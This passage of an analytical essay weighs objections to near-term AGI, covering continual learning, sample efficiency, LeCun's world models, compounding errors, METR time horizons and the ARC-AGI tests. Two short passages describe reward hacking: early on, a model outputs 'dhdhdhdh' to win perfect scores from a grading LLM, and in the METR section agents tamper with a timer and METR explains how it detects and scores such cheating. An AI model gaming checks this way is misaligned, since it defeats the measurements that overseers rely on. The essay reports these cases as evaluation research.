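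Developers could instead have a second LLM mark each step, but the model being trained then learns to write bad solutions that the second LLM scores highly. In one case he described, a model's scores suddenly became perfect. Its solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string that was not in the marking model's training data and that it rated as certainly correct.

Karpathy thought in October 2025 that such problems would take about a decade to work through. He said he based this on intuition formed over about 15 years of hearing people's predictions and seeing how they turned out. He also said that agents "just don't work" as a substitute for an employee or intern. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he wrote about 80 per cent of his code by hand in November but left about 80 per cent to agents in December. He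 still complained that they built on wrong assumptions without checking them. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reports that by the following autumn he was saying advanced agents could do in weeks what had once taken some of the industry's most experienced people years, although only a tiny group had access to them.

This happened without anyone giving the agents an equivalent of sleep. The faults he listed may all remain, but they mattered much less for programming than he had expected. Programming suits the agents unusually well because the files contain most of what a newcomer needs to know and tests catch many of the mistakes.

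### Patel: the employee who never improves

Patel arrived at his version by trying to get LLMs to do his chores. He spent over a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips, and rated the results five out of ten. A human editor might start no better, but would notice what the audience liked and improve. Patel compares improving an LLM's work by rewriting its instructions to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes better instructions for the next, who has never held the instrument. Patel says no set of instructions would ever be good enough.

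The analogy holds for a user who can only rewrite a prompt, but less well for developers, who can change the model's weights. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied beneath the essay that people seem to learn on the job by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to reinforcement learning. AI systems are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he regards these as differences of degree, and AI is improving at both. He also thought that ordinary further training would probably fix Patel's transcripts, and that nobody had bothered to turn this into an easy-to-use product.

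Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues in effect that jobs contain too many specific problems to train a model for each one. He recalls a dinner at which a biologist said that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and they could easily train for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because her laboratory prepares slides in its own way, the next task is different again, and building a training procedure for each would never be worthwhile. In his view, people are valuable because nobody has to build a training procedure for every task they do.

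He also thought the companies' behaviour showed that they did not expect models to learn on the job soon. They were paying to train models to use web browsers and spreadsheets, which would be a waste if models could soon learn such things at work. He partly accepts another explanation, which is that a company can train a skill into a model once and run any number of copies, so it may be worth spending far more on that training than anyone would spend on training a single employee.

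### How far notes and simulators go

Agents already keep notes, and whether an agent has learned when its files improve is partly a matter of definition. The practical problem is that notes leave things out. Claude Code summarises a long session when its context fills up, and Patel found that it would then undo an improvement he had worked hard to make with it, because the summary omitted the reason for the improvement. A better summary would fix that case, but it would not help much with a skill that nobody can put into words, which is the point of the saxophone example.

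Longer contexts avoid some of the loss because they keep the original record. Karpathy expects them to become very long through sparse attention, in which the model uses only selected parts of the earlier text for each new token. But he thinks people also turn part of what they experience into lasting changes in the brain. Patel asked whether models might learn to do this on their own if developers rewarded them for results across many sessions. Karpathy doubted it because every session starts from the same weights.

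The other workaround is to give the model its experience beforehand. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a boom in virtual environments, which are essentially video games where a model acts, earns points and can retry billions of times. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours this way. Simulators provide the goals and consequences that Sutton demands, but the big world hypothesis still applies, because a simulator contains only what its makers thought to include. The makers could simulate an office with difficult clients, but not the particular client a firm will sign next spring.

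Anthropic's leaders have been more hopeful about the problem. In August 2025 Amodei said there was some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas later predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, as Transformer reports. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. One of the people behind AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress, replied that he gave it even odds by the end of 2028. He expected an ugly version first, in which developers retrain the model every week and then every day on data from its work. Such a system would count as learning from experience if the retraining didn't erase too much of what the model knew and a week's data was enough.

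### How much data a person needs

Whether a week's data is enough depends on sample efficiency. *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Patel, 2026) estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens uses 100,000 times as much data as that person.

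Part of that gap is breadth. No adult knows tax law, organic chemistry and forty languages, while an LLM has some command of all of them. Transformer remarks that AI models may hold more raw knowledge than 100,000 people combined, a figure that would account for the whole ratio if it could be taken literally. Breadth is a weaker explanation for the amount of data developers need to teach a model a single skill. Patel reports that each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write examples and marking schemes, and that the model may then attempt every practice task hundreds or thousands of times. By comparison, a student does a textbook exercise once or twice.

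He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, also compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 to see which accounted for more of the improvement in pre-training. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that better data explained more, mainly because researchers had become better at filtering text and generating it artificially. The experiment used public data and at most about $100,000 of computing, so its result may not reflect what the leading companies do in private. If the result is right, models have improved largely because people give them better data, and much less because they learn faster.

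Greenblatt points out that an AI system that learned as efficiently as a person, for the same amount of computation, would surpass human ability almost at once. He estimates that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs to reach 10^27 before long, over 3,000 times as many. Inefficient learning may be a large obstacle, but people who find it reassuring might get little warning if it were overcome.

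### LeCun: the child and the library

LeCun counts the data differently and arrives at the opposite result. By the age of four, he says, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have some two million fibres between them, and he assumes that each carries about one byte a second. That gives

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10^14 bytes

or 115 terabytes. Against this he sets his estimate of 60 terabytes for an LLM's training text. A four-year-old has therefore taken in nearly twice as much data through her eyes as an LLM has from a library that no one could read in thousands of lifetimes. LeCun concludes that text alone will never lead to human-level intelligence.

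Patel finds that people learn from 100,000 times less data than LLMs, while LeCun finds that a small child has already taken in more data than an LLM. Both are right, because Patel counts words and LeCun counts bytes. But their findings support different criticisms of LLMs. If the bytes that come through the eyes are what matter, children are not especially efficient learners, and LLMs have too little data. If those bytes are mostly irrelevant to learning law or algebra, people do learn such subjects from far less data than LLMs, and LeCun's comparison is much less relevant.

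Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. What a child sees at one moment is nearly the same as what she saw a moment before, and her two eyes see nearly the same thing. Text is repetitive too, and the Chinchilla scaling law gives a rough correction for that. It predicts a loss of 1.88 for a model with a trillion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens. Such a model could compress those tokens to about 2.7 bits each, or about 7 terabytes in all. The child's visual data would still be larger only if it compressed by less than a factor of 17, and nobody knows whether it would. LeCun answers that repetition is useful, because a learner can discover regularities only in data that contains them.

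Children who are blind from birth pose a more serious problem for this argument. They receive none of the 115 terabytes of visual data, yet they still grow up to reason, talk and find their way around. This suggests that the quantity of visual data can't be decisive. It doesn't show that text alone is enough, because these children also learn through touch, hearing and exploring with their bodies.

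Visual data is also plentiful. Users upload around 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or 16,000 hours in about half an hour. If LLMs lacked only visual data, developers could supply it. LeCun replies that the usual training method works badly on video.

### Predicting representations instead of pixels

An LLM can give a probability to every token that might come next because its vocabulary is finite. The possible next frames of a video are too many to list. If a network has to predict the exact pixels of a tree in the wind, it will waste capacity on the position of each leaf or output a blurred average of the possibilities. A person crossing a windy street needs to know where the cars will be but can ignore the leaves.

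In 2022 LeCun proposed a design that predicts a summary of the scene instead, called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Training goes as follows:

1. Software splits a video into a part that the system sees, x, and a part that it hides, y, such as the next few seconds.
2. A network called an encoder turns x into a list of numbers, its representation. A second encoder does the same for y.
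3. A third network, the predictor, tries to work out the representation of y from that of x.
4. The penalty is the distance between the prediction and the actual representation of y, and training shifts the weights to reduce it.

Training reduces ‖P(E(x)) − E′(y)‖, where E and E′ are the encoders and P is the predictor. The encoders can leave out details that nobody could predict, so the representation can include the car without the leaves.

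The system can easily reach perfect predictions without learning anything if both encoders produce the same numbers for every video. Designers have to prevent this, for instance by making the second encoder a slowly changing average of the first instead of training it directly.

Engineers turn such a predictor into a world model that can plan by also giving it an action as input, such as a movement of a robot's arm. The system then predicts the results of many possible action sequences and picks the sequence whose predicted result is closest to its goal. It carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again.

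Meta tested this with V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025 while LeCun was still there. The system trained on more than a million hours of internet video and then on about 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. The researchers tried it on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the recordings. Given photographs of the goal and the intermediate stages, it picked up and placed a cup in 80 per cent of trials and a box in 65 per cent.

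V-JEPA 2 used 62 hours of robot data, which is impressively little. But it also trained on a million hours of video, about sixty times as long as the four-year-old in LeCun's comparison has been awake, and she can stack cups without being shown photographs of the intermediate stages. The model is evidence that a system can learn something useful about the physical world by predicting representations. It is only weak evidence that this approach is more sample-efficient than others, and it doesn't address continual learning, because it stops learning when its training ends, just as an LLM does.

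LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, which raised about a billion dollars in March 2026 to develop world models. The funding shows that investors take him seriously, but the evidence that the design works still comes mainly from his years at Meta.

### Whether AGI needs a body

One reply to LeCun is that none of this matters for AGI if AGI means matching people at intellectual work. A system that could do everything a lawyer or a physicist does at a desk would then qualify, even if it couldn't fold laundry and had no sense of how cups fall.

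Patel argues against dismissing robotics so quickly, because a person with very little practice can do useful work with one of today's robots by remote control. The hardware is therefore already good enough for many jobs, but it lacks software that learns to control it as fast as a person does. Patel complains that companies instead send people into a thousand homes to collect data on picking up dishes. On this view, robots are clumsy because of the same slow learning that troubles him in office work. Douglas, who is more optimistic, seems to have seen the same link, since he predicted in the same statement that robotics would start working much faster than people expected.

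Patel has since changed his mind about how long the obstacle can delay AGI. In December 2025 he found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's learning abilities could discover how to build AGI. By November 2026 he expected almost exactly that (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and superintelligence will follow by 2030, because so much of AI research consists of raising scores that a computer can check.

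He is still not convinced that current systems can learn on the job. Eleven days later he said that they lack basic learning abilities and that people master an unfamiliar video game much faster. GPT-6, in Patel's words, "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". This is one employer's experience, not an experiment. But video editing is done on a computer, so the lack of a body can't be what holds the system back. A fair trial would give an agent and a new human editor the same channel and the same feedback for six months, then compare how much each had improved.

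## Errors that add up over long tasks

A six-month trial would also test whether the agent could keep working without ruining its own results, since a wrong decision in the second week can spoil everything built on it. LeCun has argued in talks since 2023 that LLMs are bound to fail in this way, because each token they produce becomes part of the context for the next. Suppose every step has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and there is no way back. The chance of a faultless run of n steps is then

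(1 − e)^n

A system with a 1 per cent chance of error at each step has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake and a 0.004 per cent chance of completing 1,000. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

### Repaired errors and bunched errors

Now suppose the system notices and repairs 90 per cent of its errors. Only one step in 1,000 then leaves an unrepaired error, so the system completes 100 steps successfully about 90 per cent of the time. Its chance of completing 1,000 steps rises to 37 per cent, the same as its chance over 100 steps when it repaired nothing.

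The chance of success still falls exponentially as the task gets longer, as LeCun says. But the length at which it falls to 50 per cent is about 0.69 divided by the rate of unrepaired errors, so halving that rate doubles the length. A system that repairs 90 per cent of its errors can halve the rate by repairing 95 per cent.

LeCun's formula doesn't account for correcting mistakes, which people do constantly. Few programmers write a long program that works the first time. They run it, read the error message and change the code, and an LLM agent can do the same. Even without tools, a model that reasons before it answers can write down a wrong step, contradict it a few lines later and start again.

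The formula also treats errors as independent, so a mistake at one step doesn't make a mistake at the next more likely. But a model might instead misread its instructions in one run out of 100, get every step of that run wrong, and make no mistakes in the other 99. Its average error rate would still be 1 per cent, but its chance of a faultless run would be 99 per cent, however many steps the task had. Real errors fall somewhere between these extremes. When errors cluster, faultless runs are more common, but the remaining errors can be harder to fix, because a model that has misread its instructions will probably check its work against the same misreading.

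### What the theorems about false statements prove

Some doubters think the problem is more fundamental, because computer scientists have proved that LLMs must sometimes produce false statements, known as hallucinations. The two best-known proofs concern different things.

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) list all the LLMs in a very broad class and all the questions anyone could ask them. They define the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first LLM's answer, the correct answer to the second as something other than the second LLM's answer, and so on. Every LLM on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong, and a refinement of the argument makes each one wrong infinitely often. The proof applies to any model a computer can run, however much data it trains on.

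The proof applies equally to any other computer program, and to people if a computer could in principle simulate a brain. It also relies on a set of correct answers designed to defeat the models, and it doesn't limit how rare the errors can be. A program that erred only on questions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would be wrong infinitely often, but on only six of the first million questions.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), mostly from OpenAI, prove a result closer to practice in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. It applies to models that have finished pre-training but have had no further training. Such a model assigns a probability to every statement, so anyone could use it to sort true statements from false ones by accepting those with a high probability and rejecting the rest. If it would sort them poorly, it must also generate false statements. Roughly, its rate of false statements is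 at least twice its rate of sorting errors, minus some correction terms.

The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. This holds if the model always states a date and is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things occur in its training text.

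A model could avoid the error by saying that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, that reply is itself a hallucination, because it isn't the correct answer. Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of false statements partly to tests that give one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. If t is 0.9, a mistake loses nine points. A model that is 80 per cent sure would then expect to score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point by answering, so it would do better to abstain.

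A proof that LLMs will always make some errors doesn't show that they can't become as reliable as professionals, who also make mistakes. AGI only has to match people. A pharmacist who is unsure of a dose looks it up, and neither theorem rules out an LLM with a search tool doing the same. Researchers have to measure how often LLMs make mistakes and fail to catch them.

### How METR measures time horizons

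METR published its latest measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* evaluates public models on work relevant to AI research, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in the title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), crediting The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

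A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR arrives at it:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task. The average of their successful times is the task's length.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, with similar instructions and tools.
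3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length, and reads off where it crosses 50 or 80 per cent.

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people.

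The values below use the set of tasks that METR revised in January 2026. METR (2026) published the first four before it corrected an error in its calculations that March. The fifth is from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
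| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

### Too few long tasks

The last interval is so wide because METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. To find where a model's success rate drops to 50 per cent, METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of that point. Only 31 of the revised set's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the length of the other 26. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where its limit was. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that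 values above 16 hours were unreliable.

The trend also depends on which tasks METR includes. When it revised the set in January, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The horizon grows exponentially with either set, so that finding is much more reliable than any particular doubling time.

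*How to game the METR plot* raises a related objection. It counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered for the best models at the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon significantly. Most of those tasks were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises, which AI companies train their models on anyway. A company could therefore improve its position on the chart without making its model better at long tasks in general.

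With so few tasks, how METR scores cheating also matters. An agent asked to speed up a program might tamper with the timer instead, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses LLMs and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. Suppose a model honestly solves six of 14 tasks of a certain length and cheats on two more. Its success rate is 43 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 57 per cent if it counts as success and 50 per cent if METR excludes those two tasks. Whether that length falls within the model's 50 per cent horizon would then depend only on the scoring rule.

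Counting cheating as failure makes sense for judging what work an agent can be trusted with. But it may understate the agent's skill, because an agent that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly.

### What a 50 per cent bar leaves out

When the Mythos result caused alarm online, Marcus objected that reliability had always been the main problem with generative AI and that a 50 per cent success threshold does not address it. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he notes that the tasks are all in software and that nobody has data for success rates of 95 or 99 per cent.

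The two published horizons can differ greatly. On METR's earlier set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80 per cent horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50 per cent horizon was therefore nearly 11 times as long as the 80 per cent horizon. If errors occurred independently at a constant rate, as in LeCun's formula, it would be only about three times as long.

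The wide gap may be partly due to the curve itself. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) explains that the curve has too few adjustable parameters to fit easy and hard tasks separately. A model that improves on very hard tasks can therefore get a lower 80 per cent horizon, even if it does no worse on easier ones.

But METR has also found that a model's failures are concentrated in particular tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the earlier set. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its errors had been independent and every task equally error-prone, fewer than one task in ten would have had six successes in six attempts, and fewer than one in ten would have had six failures.

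This counts against LeCun's formula, but it is not entirely good for users. If attempts were independent, four tries at a task with a 50 per cent success rate would succeed at least once 94 per cent of the time. If instead a third of tasks always fail, a third always succeed and the rest succeed half the time, the average success rate is still 50 per cent, but four tries are enough on only about 65 per cent of tasks. Users also need a way to tell which attempt succeeded. A 50 per cent success rate can be very useful when a program checks the result in seconds, but it is of little use when checking takes as long as doing the work.

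METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring it would require a large number of very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate. Extrapolating from the existing curve doesn't work either. Applying the formula to Claude Opus 4.5's two published values gives a 99 per cent horizon of about seven seconds, which mostly reflects how unreliable a two-parameter curve is so far from the data. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have.

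The 80 per cent horizon has risen. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads Claude Mythos Preview's off METR's chart as about four hours, almost as long as Claude Opus 4.5's 50 per cent horizon a few months earlier. This suggests that dependable performance lags behind occasional success but is improving. It doesn't show whether agents will reach the error rate of one in a thousand that some jobs require. People also fail some of these tasks, and METR leaves their failed attempts out of its average times, so the horizon cannot show how agents' reliability compares with people's.

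### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions and results that software can score. METR acknowledges that they are "cleaner" than most real work. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it assessed their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. It also warns that its task times are for people new to the project. Regular employees would usually be faster, so a week-long task on METR's scale might take them a day or less.

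OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents did best at monitoring training runs, with 79 per cent, but reached only 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

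By METR's measure, agents can do a week's work, but in these results they fail at half of the tasks that take an afternoon. The results differ partly because the two organisations count different people's time. Naam says an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times as fast as the people METR times. An expert who was ten times as fast would finish their 40-hour week of work in four hours, which is close to the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time.

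The discrepancy is larger at an 80 per cent success rate. Naam calculates that agents succeed that often on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. The lengths he extrapolates from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, and the experts' speed can't explain a difference that large. He uses a general index of AI capability to extrapolate, which adds some uncertainty, but only a large error would remove the gap.

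Naam also argues that agents are improving much more slowly on real work than the forecasts imply. His case is good at an 80 per cent success rate, but OpenAI's numbers weaken it at lower rates. Its agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could manage at the same success rate more than doubled in seven months. The most likely explanation is that agents are getting better at hard assignments faster than they are becoming dependable at easy ones. That would support Marcus on reliability, but not the view that agents will remain unable to do long tasks.

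### Errors that nothing flags

METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes both and says that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised. Two tasks are too few to establish a limit, but the results fit the rest of the evidence about where agents struggle.

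They are also consistent with agents repairing more of their errors. The length of task that agents can complete rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to a 40-hour week, an increase of nearly 700 times, although METR used different tasks for the two figures. Under LeCun's formula, agents must have cut their rate of unrepaired errors per step by a similar factor. His claim that errors must defeat LLMs over long tasks is therefore wrong for software work that a computer can check. He could reply that reasoning, tests and tools amount to the redesign he asked for, but then his objection would no longer apply to current systems.

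A weaker version of LeCun's objection still holds. Agents can fix a mistake only if something reveals it. A failed test does this immediately, but a badly chosen experiment may run without errors and produce a tidy graph, and the agent can then spend days building on the result.

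## Solving problems unlike those seen in training

Agents do best at work that resembles what their developers trained them on, and many doubters think this resemblance explains nearly all of the agents' success. They think an LLM recombines pieces of its training data, so it fails on problems far from that data. That would rule out AGI, since people regularly have to deal with situations that nobody has written about.

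### Marcus's objection and Chollet's definition

Gary Marcus dates his version of the objection to 1998, according to R&D World. In an experiment from that period, he trained a small neural network to copy binary numbers but used only even ones as examples. When he gave it 1111, it output 1110. Because every example ended in 0, training had adjusted the weights for the last digit to produce 0 whatever the input. A person who saw the same examples would probably guess that the rule was to copy the number.

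Marcus concluded that a mind needs symbolic rules such as "output = x", where x can stand for anything. LLMs have an advantage over his network because they apply the same weights at every position in a text, so they can apply what they learn about one position to another. In 2024 he still compared them to a multiplication table, which is no help with 13 × 14 if it stops at 12 × 12. Marcus points out in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* that LLMs were markedly better at multiplying four-digit numbers than six-digit ones, though he granted that they generalise "to a modest degree". An agent with a calculator has no trouble with six-digit numbers, so the objection applies to current systems only for problems that no existing tool solves.

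François Chollet, an AI researcher, starts from a definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In outline,

intelligence = skill at unfamiliar tasks ÷ (built-in knowledge + practice)

A program that plays a game brilliantly after a billion practice games has great skill, but by this definition it may have little intelligence.

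Marcus makes a prediction about a mechanism, while Chollet proposes a measure of intelligence on which any mechanism could score well. For example, a traditional chess program applies symbolic rules without error to positions that have never occurred before, which is the kind of generalisation Marcus wants. Chollet would give it almost no credit, because it cannot learn to play anything else. If an LLM learned an unfamiliar game as quickly as a person, Chollet would count that as intelligence however the model worked internally. Marcus would want to know whether it had worked out general rules or would fail as soon as somebody changed the game.

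### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 the objection seemed to gain strong support from Apple. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that could be made harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to zero on every kind of puzzle. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached that size, and giving them the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

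In a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen objected that the models had to write out every move and that some stopped because the answer was getting too long. He also noticed that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that the models got zero for not solving them. When he asked for a program to print the moves for 15 disks, the models wrote one.

The output limit can explain only the failures on the largest puzzles. If a move takes about ten tokens, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for a Tower of Hanoi with 12 disks, which needs 4,095 moves, but the models were already failing at about ten disks. The unsolvable puzzles don't explain every river-crossing failure either, because one model could solve a Tower of Hanoi that takes 31 moves but not a river crossing that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that such river crossings were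 rare on the web, and Marcus would expect models to fail on problems that are rare in their training data.

Later experiments weakened that explanation. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, used only solvable river crossings, and the models managed cases with more than 100 pairs of passengers. They still struggled with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of about eight disks. Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, then had LLMs solve a 20-disk puzzle, which takes over a million moves, by asking for one move per call and choosing each move by a vote among several answers. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the experiment showed that LLMs could carry out a long plan but didn't test whether they could find one. The collapse Apple found seems to have had more to do with long unaided answers than with unfamiliar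 problems.

### How the ARC-AGI tests work

Chollet designed a test around his definition and published it in 2019. ARC Prize, a foundation he co-founded, now runs it as ARC-AGI-1 together with two successors. Each puzzle in the first two versions consists of a few pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) explains that there are typically two to six pairs, that grids go up to 30 by 30 squares, and that the rule changes with each puzzle. In one type of rule, objects move as if gravity were pulling them. Here is a very small invented example, in which R, B and G are red, blue and green squares:

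```
Example 1                Example 2                Test
. R .      . . .         B . .      . . .         G . R
. . .  ->  . . .         B . .  ->  B . .         . . .  ->  ?
. . .      . R .         . . R      B . R         B . .
```

After the first example, the rule might be to move everything down two rows, turn the picture upside down, or let each square fall. The second example rules out the first two, because the red square stayed where it was instead of moving down two rows or to the top. Falling fits both examples, so in the test green lands on top of blue and red drops to the bottom of its column.

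The puzzles rely on knowledge that almost everyone has, such as what an object is and how to count, and give the solver only a few examples to learn from. This keeps the terms for built-in knowledge and practice low in Chollet's formula, at least for people. Two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each puzzle was solved by at least two untrained members of the public, of the two to ten people who tried it.

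*Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) compared models' scores on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored highest of these models, at 45.1 per cent, while GPT-5.1 scored 17.6 per cent. A year later OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 95.8 per cent, according to ARC Prize.

A high score is less impressive if the system was trained for the test, because such a system can score well without being generally intelligent. Cognizant's researchers trained a model with only 75 million weights on ARC puzzles and nothing else. Training and testing together took about four hours on one chip. The model solved about 76 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, but only about 17 per cent of ARC-AGI-2.

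### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with 135 game-like environments. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains how ARC Prize scores a level that the AI completes:

score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If a person needs ten actions and the AI needs 100, the AI scores 1 per cent. Using fewer actions than the person earns nothing extra. The score reflects Chollet's emphasis on efficiency, but it counts only actions in the game, not how much the model reasons between them.

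The human number comes from the second-best of ten first-time players, so the usual statement that people score 100 per cent is a little flattering. People have solved every environment, but a player who used one and a half times as many actions as the second-best would score only 44 per cent by the same formula. This made the gap between ordinary people and AI look larger than it was, though at launch it was still very large. The scores since then are:

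| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

The record before Claude Opus 5 was 7.8 per cent. The ARC Prize team put the improvement down to stronger logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The model turned some tasks into algebra and worked out equations for reflections without anyone suggesting it.

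When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet said that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, as Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports. The rise took about eight months, so by his standard there has been real progress. It is not AGI as his foundation defines it, which requires a system to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* still described the tests as a measure of the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. GPT-6.2 now scores 100 per cent, so ARC-AGI-3 can no longer measure any gap that remains.

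A weaker model's success on one test can transfer poorly to another, even one from the same designer. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78.1 and 5.81 per cent. The squared formula exaggerates the drop, but someone who had seen only the models' ARC-AGI-2 puzzle scores would still have badly overestimated how well they could explore an unfamiliar game.

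### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from two different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. A harness shows the model the state of the game, carries out the model's moves and controls how much of its earlier work the model can see. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets long.

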